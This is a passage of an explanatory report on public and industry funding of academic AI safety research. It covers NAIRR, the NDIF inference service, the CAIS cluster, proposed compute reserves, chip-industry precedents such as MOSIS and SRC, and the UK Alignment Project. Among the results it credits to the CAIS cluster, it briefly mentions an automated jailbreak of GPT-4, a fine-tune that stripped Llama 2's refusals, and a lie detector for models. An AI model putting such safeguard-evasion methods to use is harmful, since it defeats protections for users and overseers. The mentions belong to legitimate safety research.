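NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run NAIRR with a partner center in Texas, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That is a modest $7 million a year, and it pays for a website, training and staff to coordinate the partners rather than a large new computer. In 2023, the federal task force that designed NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years.

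Safety is a small part of NAIRR's purpose. Its goals include advancing "AI interpretability, security and trust", speeding up scientific discovery and training workers. The operations center has ties to the Genesis Mission, a White House program to accelerate science with AI. Those ties probably help NAIRR politically, but they also mean that researchers studying deceptive chatbots compete with fusion researchers for machines. Bruch reports that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. That figure covers every subject, so it is little help in estimating how much safety research NAIRR has supported.

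### One copy for many researchers

A researcher who gets time on a supercomputer still has to get the model running on it. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of chip memory, so it has to be spread across many chips and usually several machines. Few doctoral students know how to do this, and each group that manages it repeats work that other groups have already done.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Much better open models were available for part of that time. Some researchers probably chose small models because they are easier to analyze, but the difficulty of running large ones must also have been a reason.

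The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) loads each model once and lets many people use the same copy. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, leads the project. The National Science Foundation gave it $9 million in 2024, and the University of Illinois supplies most of the computing.

Suppose a researcher suspects that three neurons (individual numbers in a model's internal activity) affect whether Llama 3.1, in its version with 8 billion weights, finishes a sentence truthfully. The experiment goes like this:

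1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model without its weights. The developer can require permission at this point.
2. The researcher writes three lines of code using NNsight, a free extension of the standard programming tool PyTorch. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the", set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last word, and save the output.
3. NNsight does not run these lines immediately. It turns them into an "intervention graph", which lists the values to read from the model, the calculations to do on them and the places to put the results.
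4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and NDIF passes it to the chips that already hold the model. If the model is spread over many chips, each receives the whole graph and applies it to its own share of the weights.
5. The model processes the prompt normally until it reaches layer 16. NDIF then overwrites the three numbers, and the remaining layers work from the changed values.
6. NDIF returns only what the researcher asked to save, and the researcher's own program continues from there.

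With the three neurons turned up, the model reverses its meaning and produces "lie" instead of "truth".

A probe for false answers, like the one in the structured access example, would need two requests, one to save the model's activity and another to alter it. NNsight can also compute gradients and run training loops.

Each change affects only the request that contains it, so strangers can safely share a copy of a model. Anthropic's internal system for the same purpose, Garçon, let staff run any code inside a model, so every user needed a separate copy. In the NDIF team's tests, experiments on models with 3 billion weights or more were faster through the service than on a university cluster. The service also removed the wait for a model to load, which is longer for larger models.

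The service is now open and free to researchers. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the largest language model it lists is the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Users can also ask NDIF to load other models, including copies saved during training, the same page says. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so researchers studying newer models depend on how quickly NDIF adds them. There doesn't seem to be a public count of NDIF's users, and I don't know of a major safety finding that depended on the service. For now, the case for NDIF is mostly that it removes an obstacle many researchers had.

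NDIF could matter more if AI companies copied it. Its users send code to a model and get back only the results, which is close to what Shevlane proposed for closed models. Bau Lab presents it as a middle way between closed models, which concentrate knowledge in a few companies, and open models, which leave nobody accountable for harms. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could adopt the design without giving up their weights. To protect those weights, a company would still have to limit how much of a model's internal activity users could save, but engineering difficulty is no longer a good reason to offer no access at all.

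### Smaller and larger clusters

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, runs a much smaller scheme that has the clearest record of safety results. It lets safety researchers use its computing cluster for free. The cluster has 80 of Nvidia's A100s, an older chip than the H100, down from 256 in 2025. Even when it had 256, CAIS was accepting new outside users only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization.

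Researchers used the cluster to develop an automatic method for getting past the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models. Another group fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. A third built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for telltale patterns in the answers. Owain Evans, who later supervised the research on emergent misalignment, was an author of the lie detector paper, and Rafael Rafailov of the DPO group also worked on research that used the cluster. Some of these projects might have found chips elsewhere, but the cluster's few hundred chips supported a lot of useful work.

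Britain has spent far more. Isambard-AI, a government-funded machine at the University of Bristol, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. That is nine times the number of chips the University of Texas ordered in 2024, and about 1/300 of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Isambard-AI serves many fields besides AI safety. California's public cluster, CalCompute, is still a plan. A 2025 state law calls for a group to design it and report by January 1, 2027, but only if the legislature provides the money.

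### What 80 chips can do

An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. The CAIS cluster would then manage

80 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 10¹⁶ operations a second,

or about 2.6 × 10²² in a month.

Training takes about six operations per weight for each word piece, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the weights. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs 4.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per word piece, and a month on the cluster would train it on about 600 billion word pieces. That is enough for a respectable small model, though leading models are trained on tens of trillions.

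Companies seldom disclose how much computing goes into a frontier model, but we can estimate it roughly from their hardware. According to Klyman and colleagues, xAI was using 100,000 H100s to train a version of its Grok model in 2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If that cluster ran for 100 days at 40% efficiency, it would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A leading run in late 2026 could well be larger, since OpenAI alone had access to 17 times as much computing power by the end of 2025.

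The table compares this with other jobs. Using a trained model takes about two operations per weight and word piece instead of six.

| Job | Operations | Time on 80 A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Record Llama 405B's activity on 10,000 statements of 50 word pieces | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 40 seconds |
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model on 100 million word pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7 minutes |
| Train a 7-billion-weight model on 600 billion word pieces | 2.5 × 10²² | 1 month |
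| Train Llama 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 120 years |
| Run 100,000 H100s for 100 days | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 1,100 years |

The short times in the table are optimistic, because small jobs use chips less efficiently and a study repeats them hundreds of times. But even if recording the activity took 1,000 times as long as listed, it would still finish in half a day.

The harder requirement is memory. At two bytes per weight, Llama 405B fills 810 gigabytes, which takes at least eleven of the larger, 80-gigabyte A100s. A researcher who wants to run a 40-second experiment has to assemble all eleven first, and they then sit idle while the researcher thinks about the results. Sharing a loaded model, as NDIF does, therefore makes much better use of scarce chips than giving each group its own.

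### Catching up with the companies

The usual case for public computing starts with the cost of building models. Klyman and colleagues report that Google spent less than $1,000 on computing for its first transformer in 2017 and almost $200 million on Gemini Ultra in 2023. They argue that governments should pay to keep academics involved, because academics pursue knowledge rather than profit.

One objection is that public machines will always be behind those of companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about 16-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, and a government can easily take that long to approve and build a cluster. Governments could pool what they have. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) concludes that mid-sized economies, including European ones, probably have enough existing and planned computing between them to train frontier models within a few years, but that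 keeping up after that would probably take significantly more investment.

Most university safety research, though, needs far less computing than frontier training. A group can study why a model lies without training a rival to it, and the table shows that inspecting a model can take tens of millions of times less computing than training it. Public computing can help a professor who now has eight chips even if it doesn't match what OpenAI has.

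Inspecting an existing model is cheap, but it can't answer every question. To find out whether a different mix of training text would make a large model more honest, a researcher has to train at least two large models. Large-scale reinforcement learning is expensive too, and results from an open model may not hold for a closed one. I would still spend new public money on hosting large open models, and on engineers to run them, before trying to build a national frontier model, because hosting would help far more research groups for the same price.

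### Reserving part of the companies' computing

In 2026 several groups proposed getting computing for safety from the companies instead. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* then suggested rules for how American companies divide up their chips. A company might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also proposed that past a certain threshold, computing should shift from risky research toward customers or safety.

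A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from ordinary research, because most projects contain some of both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the reserved chips. A company that used the chips to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built.

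Under this plan, companies might keep their best methods out of the safety work to avoid publishing them, which would make the research less relevant to their products. The group accepts this weakness and would start with a minimum of about 5%, then raise it if the research proved useful.

Even 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would be a lot by academic standards. It was equivalent to about 85,000 H100s, more than 15 times the size of Isambard-AI. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing to outside safety nonprofits, and a rule could easily include universities. But donated chips would not come with access to the company's models, so outsiders would still be studying open ones. If the company kept the chips, its own staff could work on the closed models, and academics would get the published code and results.

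### Who should give up the chips

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether additional computing for safety research should come from serving customers or from research that makes models more capable. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company that starts with 50% of its computing in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can do all of a company's programming to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Over that period, computing power doubles every six months.

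The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It grows as models become more capable, and safety research reduces it. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

Gan takes a 75% probability (P) at full speed from an example by the AI Futures Project, which makes the cumulative hazard (H) about 1.39. Safety research that halved the danger at every moment would lower H to 0.69 and P to 50%. But doubling safety research's share of computing from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only a fifth, because extra computing has diminishing returns.

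A regulator tries to minimize P without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months, or delaying any advance by more than a year. Taking chips from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay any advance. Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each advance, so the same amount of computing reduces H by 25% more. But it also delays the end of the period, when the company no longer needs those chips for research and can give them to customers.

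The better source of extra safety computing depends on how much of the freed computing customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5% of the company's total computing after the period ends, the extra safety computing should come from the customers' share. Below that, some of it should come from capability research too. The table shows the best rules for different assumptions.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
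|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up a constant share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more early on | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Constant shares, if customers cannot use the freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

Spending early helps because what researchers learn at the start reduces the risk at every later stage. Adjusting the shares in twelve steps instead of two lowers the probability to 51%. If the probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

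These figures are not forecasts. The 75% is illustrative, and Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a year's pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%. The 63.5% threshold also depends heavily on how quickly extra computing is assumed to lose its value to customers. It ranges from 36.5% to far above 100%, at which point capability research should contribute whatever computing customers can use.

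If capability research already takes more than 64% of a company's computing, cutting that research is the better option in every case in the model. Anthropic's financial filing implies that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should get extra safety computing by slowing capability research. That is plausible, but the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

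The model treats safety computing as equally productive whoever uses it, so it cannot show whether a company should keep the chips or give them to universities. It also assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its computing. Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6% of its research computing, but that estimate covers a single week in 2026 and relies on staff's best-effort labels. A regulator would need much better records to enforce even the 5% minimum.

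## Semiconductors: how universities got chips made

Chip researchers were unable to afford the equipment they needed decades before AI researchers had the same problem. By 1980 few universities could hope to run a factory as good as a chip company's. Even so, in the fall of 1979 students and staff at about a dozen universities designed chips, sent the designs over a computer network to be made, and received the finished chips about a month later.

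### Many designs on one wafer

A factory makes chips on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon, by adding and shaping one layer at a time. Each layer needs a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern. A set of masks costs roughly the same whether the wafer holds hundreds of copies of one chip or a few copies each of many. Someone testing a new design needs only a few copies, so most of a wafer holding only that design goes to waste.

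Sharing was difficult in the 1970s because a designer had to understand how a particular factory made its chips. Carver Mead, who taught chip design at Caltech, noticed that students with no background in the physics could finish ambitious designs once they had learned the basics. He and Lynn Conway, who led a group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, worked out a much simpler method. Its rules gave the smallest allowed widths and gaps as multiples of a single length, λ (lambda). For example, if the minimum width of a wire is 2λ, that minimum is 5 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) at a factory where λ is 2.5 microns, and 2 microns at a later one where λ is 1 micron.

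A factory had to tell designers little more than its value of λ and some electrical measurements. Designers sent back a file in a standard format that listed the shapes on each layer. The factory could therefore keep its manufacturing process secret, and designers didn't have to learn it. Rules loose enough to suit several factories waste some space on the chip, but that hardly matters in a prototype.

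The 1979 trial tested the method on a large scale, as Conway (1982) recounts in *The MPC Adventures*. The universities sent in 82 projects by 124 designers. Xerox staff combined them into two sets of masks, Hewlett-Packard made the wafers, and the packaged chips went out 29 days after the deadline. Masks and wafers for a single prototype normally cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months.

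Suppose each of the two shared sets, with its wafers, cost as much as an expensive ordinary prototype. The cost per project would be

2 × $20,000 / 82 ≈ $490,

or about $370 at the lower price. This agrees with Conway's own figure of a few hundred dollars. Making the 82 chips separately would have cost between $1.2 million and $1.6 million.

As with the engineered mice, the low price helped newcomers, bringing in people who knew what they wanted a chip to do but had never made one. Ron Rivest, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, had taken one course and designed one small chip before he worked with several colleagues on a prototype encryption chip in the spring of 1980.

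It also helped Conway, who needed many users to find the mistakes in a new design method and to persuade engineers to trust it. About 12 universities taught the method in 1979–80, and more than 80 taught it the year after. Hewlett-Packard and the computer maker DEC started courses for their own engineers.

In January 1981 a permanent service called MOSIS took over the work for universities and military contractors. The University of Southern California ran it with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. Chips came back in four to ten weeks, according to DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service*. MOSIS completed 12,201 projects in the 1980s for universities, government laboratories and companies, according to a DARPA report cited in *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025).

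DARPA and the National Science Foundation paid for student chips from 1985 to 1996. After that funding ended, MOSIS kept making the chips in wafer space that paying customers had left unused. USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005) quotes a comparison of the production runs to a bus that leaves on schedule: "The student work goes in the empty seats." The student chips mainly required extra staff time, since beginners' questions took one or two weeks of work per run.

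### Rivals paying for shared research

MOSIS gave academics a way to make chips, but they still needed money for research. In 1982 Intel's cofounder Robert Noyce and other industry leaders set up the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) to fund that research. Their companies were losing ground to Japanese chip makers and could no longer easily afford the rising cost of their own laboratories, according to Warren in *Semiconductor Research Corporation*.

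The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC) is a nonprofit that collects money from companies and spends it at universities. It funds "precompetitive" research, work that several rivals need and none would pay for alone. Each company then uses the results to develop its own products in private. SRC's *Request for Information on How To Structure Proposed New Program* (2011) describes three programs, which differ in how soon companies expect to use the research.

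| Program | Expected time until use | Share paid by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Global Research Collaboration | 3–5 years | Almost all |
| Focus Center Research Program | 5–10 years | 50–60% |
| Nanoelectronics Research Initiative | More than 10 years | 15–30% |

Governments paid most of the rest. The pattern roughly fits the stage model of research. SRC thought even the smallest company share was worth having. Companies would lose interest if they paid nothing, but they probably wouldn't join if they had to pay more for such distant research.

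Member companies agree on a list of research needs and choose the projects. In the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, also took part in these decisions. SRC recommends that each member that contributes money have one vote, and that members aim for consensus. Organizations that receive the research money generally shouldn't be members, because they would have a conflict of interest. A typical project lasts three years, about as long as a doctoral student's research. Engineers from the companies advise the students and sometimes work with them on campus.

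The university owns any patent on what its researchers invent alone, and every SRC member can use the invention without paying. This keeps one company from shutting out the others, but it makes the invention less attractive to an investor who wants exclusive rights. MIT's *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* (2023) warns that SRC's claims can extend to earlier inventions that the new work depends on. If a professor fails to list one before the contract starts, SRC's members can use it for free. MIT strongly encourages its faculty to propose projects that need none of their earlier inventions.

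Researchers can publish, but they must send SRC a copy of any paper, poster or set of slides at least 60 days ahead. SRC can delay publication by another 30 days to remove confidential information or file a patent. These terms don't let it block a paper because it dislikes the result. A 90-day wait would rarely have mattered to research with a ten-year horizon, but it is a long time for a report on a flaw in a chatbot.

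The graduates may have been as valuable to the companies as the papers. SRC reports that about two-thirds of its students went on to jobs at member companies or in universities, although it did not require them to. It calls hiring them "in some sense the most effective form of technology transfer". The figure combines the two kinds of employer, so it doesn't show how many students the companies hired.

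SRC was not a neutral judge of its own record, since it wrote this account to advise NIST on a new program that would fund industry consortia. In 1996, a council of government and industry representatives that advised the secretary of defense described SRC as too focused on the short term. But SRC said its research typically took 10 to 12 years to reach a product.

### The FinFET

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, controls whether current can flow through a channel beneath it. As chip makers shortened the channel to fit more transistors on a chip, the gate had less control over the current, and some leaked through even when the switch was off.

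Chip makers coped by using a higher voltage than they had planned, which wastes power. The power a chip uses is proportional to the square of the voltage. On the historical trend, transistors of the 45-nanometer generation should have run at 0.45 volts, but they needed 0.9, so they used

(0.9 / 0.45)² = 4

times as much power as they should have. Chenming Hu, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, gives these figures in IEEE Spectrum's *The Origins of Intel's New Transistor, and Its Future* (2011). Hu's group found a better solution, which was to stand the channel up as a thin ridge, or fin, and wrap the gate around it. They called this a fin field-effect transistor, or FinFET.

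The idea had precursors in industry. Texas Instruments studied a related design in the mid-1980s, and Digh Hisamoto of Hitachi published a closer one in 1990, according to O'Reagan and Fleming's *The FinFET Breakthrough and Networks of Innovation in the Semiconductor Industry, 1980–2005* (2018). Several of the Berkeley researchers credited Hisamoto with the basic idea, though Hu remembers arriving at it independently.

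In about 1996, when the industry's transistors measured 250 nanometers, DARPA asked for proposals to build them at 25 nanometers or less. Industry planners did not expect to reach even 35 nanometers until 2014. IBM and AT&T applied, so some companies were also thinking that far ahead. Hu wrote much of Berkeley's proposal, and DARPA awarded Berkeley the contract in 1997.

Hu led the project with two other professors, Tsu-Jae King Liu and Jeffrey Bokor. At least 18 students, postdocs and visitors from industry made important contributions. Xuejue Huang, a graduate student, built the working device. Hisamoto joined on leave from Hitachi, and the group used equipment at Stanford and a nearby national laboratory. They published the result in 1999, and within months Intel invited Hu to visit.

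Intel announced in May 2011 that it would mass-produce a version of the FinFET. The delay was partly because ordinary transistors kept working for longer than expected, and as Hu told IEEE (2020), "you never fix anything that's not broken." But a university also could not have done the remaining work. The height and width of the fins must be almost identical across a chip with a billion or more transistors, whereas a laboratory needs only a few good transistors to show that the design works. Intel also had to redesign its circuits around the new transistor, and some competitors thought it was making a disastrous multibillion-dollar gamble.

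In *Radical new Intel transistor based on UC Berkeley's FinFET* (2011), Mark Bohr, a senior researcher at Intel, said the Berkeley work and Intel's own research in the 2000s had both built confidence in the design. Berkeley had shown that the transistor could work at very small sizes and had found a practical way to make it. Intel then made it reliable in mass production.

O'Reagan and Fleming argue that the FinFET succeeded partly because factories already knew how to make that kind of transistor, so companies could keep most of their equipment and expertise. They also found that Hu's group had unusually wide connections. Its members shared patents with people who had worked at several rival companies, while the networks of two leading IBM inventors stayed mostly inside IBM. Patents record only a small part of what people share, but the pattern suggests that a university can be useful for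 bringing together knowledge from competing companies.

### Falling behind the leading factories

In the 1980s MOSIS stayed fairly close to the best commercial technology. Its finest process that decade was 1.2 microns, and Intel's 486 processor, released in 1989, used 1 micron. The gap grew as transistors shrank and a few rules based on a single length could no longer describe what a factory could make. Each process now has its own design kit, a large set of rules and transistor models. For advanced processes, factories generally give the kit only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. A professor who signs may be unable to publish a full layout or share the files with a group that wants to repeat the work.

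Openly published design kits exist only for older processes. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American chip maker, released one for a 130-nanometer process, which leading companies had introduced almost two decades earlier. That process is good enough for teaching and many kinds of circuit, but not for testing how a design behaves in the newest transistors.

Sharing a wafer divides the cost among projects but does not stop it from rising. In 1979, each set of masks served an average of 41 projects. If a set for an advanced process costs $10 million, each project's share at that average would still be about $244,000.

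Public money could make up the difference, but in the United States it has proved unreliable. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $11 billion for chip research. Much of it was to go to Natcast, a nonprofit that would run a national research center with three large facilities. The facilities were meant to fill the gap between small experiments in university laboratories and a company's production line, according to a former official quoted in *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025). The FinFET took about a decade to cross that gap.

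In August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew up to $7.4 billion from Natcast. Lutnick (2025) wrote in a letter that the previous administration had set up Natcast illegally. The Justice Department supported this view, although it had earlier suggested informally that the plan was lawful. The three facilities lost their funding.

SRC lost funding too. In January 2025 it won $285 million for an institute that would use computer simulations to improve chip manufacturing, but by December the government had canceled the award. Lofgren and Stevens (2025), two Democrats on the House science committee, wrote that more than 100 partners had already joined the institute, and that few companies would want to work with an agency that breaks its commitments.

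The Commerce Department canceled awards worth a total of $7.8 billion of the $11 billion, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. As of August 2026, the department did not have a detailed plan for a new national center. It has said it will still spend the money, and it expects proposals of at least $10 million. It also strongly recommends that applicants offer taxpayers a financial return, which a start-up can do more easily than a doctoral project because it can offer shares.

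Belgium has had more success with imec, a chip research center that opened in 1984 with only public funding. By 2024 companies paid 75% of its budget. American officials had hoped Natcast would develop similarly, but it closed after about two years.

### Chips and AI models

OpenAI's fine-tuning service worked rather like MOSIS, since customers sent in a file and never learned how OpenAI had trained the original model. Many customers can also share one copy of a large model if each adds only a small adapter, much as many designs shared a wafer. MOSIS is an encouraging precedent for companies opening such services to researchers, because it showed that outsiders can use an expensive facility without learning its secrets.

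The comparison fails for training a model from scratch. Two mask sets carrying 82 designs produced 82 different chips. If 82 researchers each had an idea for better training data and a company put all 82 ideas into two training runs, it would get two models, and it would be very hard to tell which ideas had worked. Researchers can share the cost of studying a finished model far more easily than the cost of making one.

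Chip companies and AI companies also have different incentives. A chip factory that accepted a student's design was making the student's product. A failure reflected on the student, and a student whose chip worked might become a customer or an employee. Intel had good reason to invite Hu, because his transistor would improve its processors. A safety researcher, however, examines the AI company's own product, and a successful result may embarrass the company.

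AI companies need trained graduates, as chip makers did, but they don't have to open their best models to get them, because students can learn on recent open-weight models. Access to these models makes AI academics far better off than chip designers with a 130-nanometer kit, but it also gives the companies less reason to help the academics.

AI companies have more reason to pool money for safety research than SRC's view of software would suggest. SRC named software and drugs as industries in which companies think even early university research is valuable only if one of them owns it. But if a university found a dependable way to detect when a model is lying, every developer could use it, and each would also benefit from its rivals using it, because a serious accident at one company could bring public anger and strict rules on all of them.

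Other safety work is competitive. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes or refuses fewer harmless requests, so a company that learns how to train one may prefer to keep the method to itself. The most promising subjects for a shared fund are therefore ways of testing models, tools for looking inside them, and basic research on why training goes wrong. Academics could do much of this on open models, and companies could then try the results on their own models, much as Intel did with the FinFET.

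Chip makers could also wait longer for research results because they planned against a public roadmap that looked 15 years ahead. An AI company that replaces its main model several times a year may see little point in a three-year project. Cooperation among rivals can also raise antitrust concerns. O'Reagan and Fleming note that government involvement helped protect SEMATECH, a separate chip consortium that began in 1987, from that threat. A safety consortium might need similar protection.

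A consortium run like SRC would be a poor way to fund critics. Its members choose projects by consensus, so a company could argue against a study likely to expose a weakness in its product. The rule on confidential information would also matter more, because almost everything about a closed model's internals is confidential. NIST's role in SRC suggests a partial remedy of giving public bodies enough votes to approve a study that the companies don't want.

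## The Alignment Project and who pays for university safety research

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public body, runs a shared fund for safety research called the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, so academics can now use money from the companies that build AI to study how to control it.

### Sixteen backers and sixty projects

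The Alignment Project started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Other early backers included Anthropic, several Canadian and British public bodies, and philanthropic groups such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million from 16 backers, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

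The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one application in 13 succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

The institute highlighted three of the projects, two of them at universities. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part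 proposes hypotheses and another checks them. None of the three projects seems to require access to the internals of a company's best model.

The grant terms suit universities less well than the research topics do. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects the institute funded itself and six to 24 months for others. Grants can pay a doctoral student for work on the project but not for a full four-year PhD, and a student can lead a project only if the university employs them. The government promised a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and described a similar program that year as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who hired someone on a first-round grant therefore cannot rely on a second one to keep employing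 them.

### What a funder can see or stop

A funder can influence research by pressing for a particular result or by choosing which topics and people to fund. A contract can forbid pressure on results, but it does much less to limit those choices.

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, institute staff first judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. They then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria, so a company could favor projects that suited it.

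OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant paid for more of the projects experts had already vetted and did not influence the selection process. At the average grant size, the £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects. Some partners support projects in their own countries. In *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, Brooks (2026) describes four Canadian projects that will each receive up to $165,000 a year.

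Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funds the institute, has published its standard grant agreement. Researchers own their results and give the government a free license to use them. They may spend grant money on publishing, and the agreement does not require them to submit papers for approval. But they must report every month, and DSIT normally pays them only after they have done the work. DSIT can also change a project's scope, refuse to let a researcher accept other funding for it, or end the grant with 30 working days' notice.

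The researcher, by contrast, cannot change the project without written agreement. Someone who noticed an effect like emergent misalignment halfway through a study of secure code would need permission to use the grant to pursue it. The government would probably agree, since it wants useful findings. Still, the contract removes some of the freedom that the economic case for universities depends on.

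These terms apply only to projects that the British government funds, and other funders may set different ones. UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that private investors might want to protect commercially sensitive information. A company could therefore ask for a say over papers from projects it funds, though there is no public evidence that one has.

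The institute has its own reason to avoid offending AI companies, because it relies on them to let it test models before release. A study that embarrassed one of them could make that access harder to get. This conflict of interest is weaker than a company's would be in judging research on its own product, but public control of the fund does not remove it entirely.

### Grants straight from a company

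When a company gives grants directly, it chooses both the topics and the researchers. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits per project for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers spend the credits on Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning such models. Thinking Machines had just released two open-weight models, and its suggested topics include making open models safer and finding out why alignment fails. These topics are useful to the public as well as to the company. The credits also give academics a partial replacement for the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is closing, although they cannot use Tinker to study GPT-4o.

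Some grants support a single student. Mace AI, a small company, is paying for a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's University of Virginia lab, which studies how AI systems make decisions (Mace AI, 2026). The company's chief scientist, Greg Frank, values university research partly because other people can inspect and verify the methods. The fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. A doctorate takes much longer than a year, so the student may want the renewal and hesitate to criticize the company, even if nobody there asks for a favorable result.

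### Topics: what companies and universities publish

If companies steer research toward topics that suit them, their publications should show which ones. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). With the help of OpenAI's models, the team picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. They divided credit for each paper among the authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half the paper and half its citations.

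By this count, safety made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. The companies' safety citations went mainly to alignment and testing work, while research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more safety citations than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI research, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

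Citation totals can depend on very few papers. The data left out the main version of OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total from about 17,700 to more than 30,000.

Strauss and colleagues warn that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses or business risks. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of the 1,178 safety papers, and they come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The table gives the number of papers on each subject, with the share of each group's total in brackets.

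| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
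| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The universities' lead comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their papers as universities did to factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice quickly. This fits the prediction that companies will concentrate on safety work that improves a product. The shares were about equal for persuasion and flattery, on which the two groups together produced only 22 papers in five years.

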